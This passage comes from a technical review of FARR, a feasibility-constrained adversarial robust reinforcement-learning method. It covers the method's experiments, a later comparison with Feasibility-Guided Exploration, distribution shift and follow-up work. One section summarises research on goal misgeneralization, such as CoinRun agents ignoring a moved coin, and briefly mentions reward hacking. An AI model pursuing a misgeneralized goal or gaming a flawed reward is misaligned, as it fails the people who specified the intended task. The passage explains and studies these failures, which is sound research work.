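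The experimenters also gave λ to FARR but not to its rivals, then scored every method on the conditions that λ defines. That is a reasonable way to check whether FARR optimises what it is supposed to, and the results show that it does. A developer choosing a method would also want to see minimax training with sensible hand-set force limits, or domain randomization over feasible forces only. Either would be practical with two parameters. The experiments also don't show what happens when the developer's λ is wrong for the conditions the robot later meets.

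The robot tests have a less obvious weakness. The specialists that define the feasible set learn by the same kind of reinforcement learning as FARR's evaluators. If that algorithm can't find the right gait under some force, the evaluator and the test will probably both label the force infeasible. FARR's score then wouldn't drop for ignoring a condition that a better learner could handle. Averaging over seven seeds reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove a weakness that all seven share. Lava World avoids this problem because its rules determine the feasible set.

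Both sets of experiments are also small. Lava World's adversary chooses one cell, and the robots' adversary chooses two numbers. The argument for FARR is that some simulators have so many interacting settings that nobody can write down the limits, but none of the four environments is that complex. Lanier and colleagues present their results as a reason to develop better ways of searching for conditions and estimating achievable returns, which seems about right.

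Anyone wanting to repeat the work would probably have to write their own code. Lanier and colleagues promise a link to their code, under the MIT licence, in an updated version of the paper, but the October 2022 revision only repeats this promise. The paper's NeurIPS poster page has neither a code link nor public reviews. ML Anthology's *Fox, Roy*, a publication list that runs to 2025, includes FARR only as a 2022 workshop paper. The paper does give the network sizes, learning rates, training budgets and penalties, so these wouldn't have to be guessed.

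## Later tests and the bearing on distribution shift

In 2026 a group from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory ran FARR as one of eight baselines for their own method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE). The group, whose feasibility classifier was mentioned earlier, published the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with Oswin So and Eric Yang Yu as joint first authors.

Their problem is narrower than FARR's. The agent only has to stay out of unsafe states, such as a fall or a collision. If it fails, it loses 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it earns 0. The aim is to find the largest set of conditions Θ′ on which a single policy never fails:

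$$\max_{\Theta'\subseteq\Theta}|\Theta'|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_\pi\min_{\theta\in\Theta'}U(\pi,\theta)=0$$

FGE repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy on a mixture of conditions. About 2 per cent come from the base distribution, 88 per cent are conditions that a classifier currently labels infeasible, and 10 per cent come from a rehearsal list.
2. Update the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
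3. Record as feasible every condition the policy survived, since the simulator has no randomness.
4. Retrain the classifier on a mixture of these recorded conditions and the latest episodes.
5. Use a second classifier, which predicts where the current policy will fail, to pick the known-feasible condition it handles worst. Add that condition to the rehearsal list.

The mixture in step 4 deals with misleading failures. Suppose the policy once survived a condition but now always fails it. If the condition is equally common in both sources, half of its labels are positive, which is just enough for the classifier to keep classifying it as feasible. An impossible condition never produces a positive label, so a perfectly trained classifier would never classify one as feasible. A real network has to interpolate between the conditions it has seen, and can misclassify some.

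FARR tries to keep infeasible conditions away from the protagonist, whereas FGE spends most of its training on conditions that look infeasible. Some of these are impossible, so practice on them is wasted, but it shouldn't teach the policy to give up, because the policy loses 1 there whatever it does. In the game with the bowl and the locked cabinet, where a failed attempt is penalized more than staying still, the same mixture could again lead the policy to refuse to try.

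### The tasks and results

FARR was tested on five tasks. In ToyLevels, an agent starts from different positions and steers past obstacles as it falls down a map. In Dubins, a car shares a circular two-lane road with two other cars whose speeds vary. In the third task, a hopping robot starts at different points on or between two platforms. In the fourth, a simulated cheetah must keep its head within a band while the platform under it moves up and down. In the fifth, an aircraft follows another in formation, staying 500 to 1,000 feet away and within a narrow range of angles.

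So and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and counted a condition as feasible if any method, in any seed, kept the agent safe there. The safety rate is the share of feasible conditions in which a method keeps the agent safe. Coverage gain is the same share computed only over the hard conditions, where domain randomization failed in every seed. Coverage loss is the share of conditions domain randomization could handle in which the method fails.

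FGE came close to a 100 per cent safety rate on all five tasks and had the highest coverage gain on each. So and colleagues report that it covered over 50 per cent more hard conditions than the best existing method. On the harder tasks, the other methods trailed it by 40 to 90 per cent. So and colleagues show FARR's scores only in charts and never name it as the runner-up in the text. Pinto and colleagues' adversarial method had the second-highest coverage gain on three tasks, but it also failed in the most conditions that domain randomization could handle.

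In the hopping robot task, the difference came from starts over the gap between the platforms, where the robot needs a difficult recovery move to avoid falling through. By the middle of training, FGE was spending a third of its samples on the gap, and it eventually learned the move. FARR and the three other environment-design methods did not concentrate on the gap nearly as well. When So and colleagues removed the 88 per cent component from FGE in the driving task, coverage dropped sharply, so searching among unsolved conditions seems to account for much of FGE's advantage.

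### The cost of one policy per condition

So and colleagues mainly criticize FARR for training a separate policy for every condition it checks. With a fixed computing budget, checking more conditions means checking each one less well. They add that a policy trained only on a very hard condition may never learn it, even if the condition is feasible, because some skills have to be learned on easier cases first. For example, a specialist that always starts over the gap gets no practice at landing or balancing on the platforms. If it falls every time, every episode returns −1, so it has little to learn from, and FARR would leave the gap out of training.

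ToyLevels shows why FARR needs more computation when hard but feasible conditions are rare. In its base distribution, 90 per cent of starts are easy, 9.99 per cent are impossible and 0.01 per cent are hard but feasible. The hard starts lead into a narrow passage where a current pushes the agent to the right, so it has to move left early and keep steering left. At three random draws a round, FARR would draw a hard start about once every 3,300 rounds, after training about 10,000 evaluators. The evaluator that got the hard start would still have to learn the passage within its training budget.

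FGE also needs many draws. Once its classifier has labelled the easy starts feasible, about one in 1,000 of the remaining starts is hard, so FGE would try a hard start roughly once every 1,100 episodes. But FGE needs only one episode per draw, while FARR needs a whole training run.

Mead and colleagues found a related problem in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocks the only route and the agent must first fetch a key. Methods that pick from randomly generated mazes worked when the mazes were small but failed as they grew. Mead and colleagues instead train a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it, which gives the generator more precise feedback about which parts caused the agent difficulty.

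### How much weight the comparison can bear

The comparison is good evidence that FARR's search struggles with rare conditions, but a weak test of FARR's objective. So and colleagues gave each evaluator 50,000 "PPO steps", which could mean either simulator timesteps or rounds of updates. If they are timesteps, the evaluators had less than 1 per cent of the 7 million that Lanier and colleagues used for HalfCheetah. If they are rounds of updates, each evaluator trained for about as long as the main policy did on most of the tasks.

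They also class FARR as a regret method and describe its evaluators as estimating regret. FARR's objective and regret largely coincide on pass-or-fail tasks like these, so the label may have made little difference. But the only settings they list for FARR are the 50,000 steps and the three conditions per round. They give no value for λ or C, so it's hard to tell whether they applied the penalty as Lanier and colleagues defined it.

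The safety rate averages over feasible conditions, while FARR is meant to raise the worst case. Under FARR's own measure, a policy that always fails on even one feasible condition scores −1, so most of the methods would probably tie. One task used by So and colleagues, landing a spacecraft from camera images, has nine parameters, but they ran only FGE, domain randomization and two curriculum methods on it. FARR therefore remains untested on the kind of many-parameter simulator that motivated it.

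With random forces like those in FARR's robot experiments, one lucky episode could lead FGE to put an impossible condition on its feasible list. As So and colleagues acknowledge, randomness would complicate FGE more than it does domain randomization.

### Which shifts FARR covers

FARR's protection against distribution shift is easiest to state for a changed mix of feasible conditions. Let μ be any probability distribution over the feasible set. The protagonist's average return under μ can't be lower than its return under the worst feasible condition:

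$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[U(\sigma_p,\theta)\big]\ \ge\ \min_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}^{\lambda}}U(\sigma_p,\theta)$$

This is true of any policy, but FARR makes the right-hand side as high as possible, so the developer doesn't need to know μ. In the cabinet game, suppose the bowl is in the left cabinet 90 per cent of the time during testing and only 10 per cent in use. The average for a robot that always tries falls from 1.9 to 1.1, but no mix of the two open cabinets can take it below 1.

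The promised floor holds only if training gets close to an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, raise this objection to earlier environment-design methods, which don't guarantee that training will get there. They prove that a different procedure converges, at least to a locally optimal policy, when the adversary adjusts its weights over a fixed, finite list of conditions. The proof covers adversaries scored by either regret or negative return. It might also cover FARR's payoffs, but somebody would still have to find the hard conditions and check that they are feasible.

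FARR gives no guarantee about conditions outside the uncertainty set, Θ. A developer can make Θ very broad and still leave something out, because Θ contains only conditions the simulator can represent. If the simulated floor is always rigid, no setting of friction or mass will prepare a robot for a floor that sags.

Infeasible conditions are a different case, because the developer may have included them in Θ and FARR then trains the protagonist to disregard them. This is a problem only when the agent's behavior still matters after the task becomes impossible. A car that can't avoid a crash should still brake, and a robot that can't reach a shelf shouldn't damage it trying. In the cabinet game, the FARR robot tries the locked cabinet and gets −1, while the overcautious minimax robot gets 0. A developer could reward graceful failure and lower λ so that these conditions count as feasible, but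 the adversary might then concentrate on them again.

FARR doesn't guarantee good average performance either. In the earlier cart-pole table, FARR selects policy B over policy A because B does better under the hard force. If 95 per cent of the pushes in use are light, A averages about 91 and B about 68, so the developer gives up a quarter of the average return to do better on the other 5 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be.

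### When the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can also stay competent after a shift but pursue the wrong goal, even when the reward is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the title term for cases where a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which agents often run to the end of the level and ignore a coin that the experimenters have moved elsewhere.

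Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether the choice of training conditions can prevent goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner 99 per cent of the time. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the average return, so training that gets within 1 per cent of the best average may settle on that behaviour. Their first theorem generalises this by showing that a policy can count as nearly optimal while following the wrong goal if the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the error left by training.

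A regret-maximising adversary would instead pick the mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the corner-seeking mouse misses all the reward it could have earned. The second theorem applies to a policy that can see which level it is in and whose largest regret is within ε of the lowest possible. After any shift among the available levels, that policy's average return will be within ε of the best possible. This is because a policy that sees the level could in principle have zero regret everywhere, so one within ε of the minimum loses at most ε on any level. When the policy can't see everything about the level, the bound is weaker.

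They tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the agent may learn to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Distinguishing levels made up 0.001 to 10 per cent of the training levels, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. The test used 256 distinguishing levels.

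Agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing in the corner and key tasks, or about 1 per cent in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1 per cent. The best combination paired an adversary that could edit levels with a program that calculated the best achievable return exactly, and it worked in all three tasks even at 0.001 per cent.

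Without that program, the same adversary did worse than domain randomization in the key task. It estimated the best achievable return from the highest score the agent had ever reached on a level. High scores rarely happen by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the adversary favored the wrong levels. FARR's evaluators could make the same error.

Choosing training conditions adversarially can therefore find rare cases that reveal a wrong goal. But this requires that the cases be available in training and that the reward be correct when they occur, both of which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as assumptions. An adversary that only replays randomly drawn levels can't help if none of those levels distinguishes the wrong goal from the intended one.

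They didn't test FARR, and its objective offers less protection than a regret objective. Suppose again that the policy can see the level. An exact solution to the FARR game then earns at least λ on every feasible level, so it can fall short of the best possible return by as much as the highest achievable return minus λ. The gap is small if all feasible levels allow similar returns. But suppose the hardest feasible level allows a return of only 0.3, while on another level a mouse that visits the corner before looking for the cheese gets 0.4 where 0.9 was possible. FARR's adversary will stay on the hardest level, so training won't push the mouse to stop visiting the corner. Raising λ to 0.5 would remove the hardest level and expose the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note the same weakness in ordinary minimax training, which can produce the wrong goal when some situations allow only low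 returns.

### What FARR's authors did next

McAleer is a co-author of the alignment survey by Ji and colleagues, which treats learning under distribution shift as one of four main areas of research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. The survey divides the methods for this into changes to the training data and changes to the learning algorithm. Adversarial training is in the first group because it can widen the range of situations a system learns from. The survey also treats goal misgeneralization as one of two main ways that alignment fails, along with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed reward without doing what people wanted.

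McAleer also continued the game-theoretic work. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, with McAleer as last author, considered disturbances that persist over time. Many robust methods let the adversary change its disturbance freely at every step, so a simulated wind could blow hard from the south-east and then at once from the north-west. Real wind usually changes more gradually. If pₜ is the disturbance at step t, their adversary must satisfy two limits:

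$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon$$

The attack has two limits, one on its size and one on how fast it can change. The second is usually a fifth of the first. Limiting how fast an attack changes can make it more harmful, since steady pressure from one side may be harder for a robot to resist than alternating pushes.

Their method, GRAD, uses PSRO as FARR does, but it trains a new adversary each round with reinforcement learning instead of drawing conditions at random. They tested GRAD on five simulated robots and trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent. When the adversary distorted the robots' observations in this gradual way, GRAD's average return was 45 per cent higher than the strongest baseline's. When it disturbed the actions of a humanoid robot, the advantage was 40 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for disturbances that could change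 freely. GRAD performed about as well as the baselines when there was no attack, so its robustness didn't reduce average return much.

GRAD has no feasibility threshold, though. Liang and colleagues took the maximum disturbance size for each robot from earlier work, so they still relied on limits chosen by hand.

Lanier and Fox turned to shifts that the simulator can't represent. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, point out that tuning a simulator's parameters may not be enough if no setting comes close to the real environment. They also warn that domain randomization over a broad range can make a policy overly conservative. Their method, ReDRAW, corrects the simulator's predictions with a small amount of real data:

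1. Train a world model in simulation. This is a network that compresses each camera image into a short code and predicts the next code from the current one and the robot's action.
2. Freeze the model and record the robot moving in the real environment.
3. Train a small second network to correct the predicted codes so that they match the recordings.
4. Train the policy inside the corrected model, using the reward learned in simulation.

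ReDRAW's correction needed 10,000 recorded steps, or about 17 minutes of driving, and no reward measurements on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that follows lanes using a camera. In four simulated tasks where the physics changed between training and use, ReDRAW adapted better from little data than standard ways of retraining a model. It assumes that the robot's observations contain everything needed to predict what happens next, whereas FARR hides θ from the agent. It also adapts the policy only to the environment in the recordings, so a developer preparing a robot for many unknown warehouses would need data from each one.
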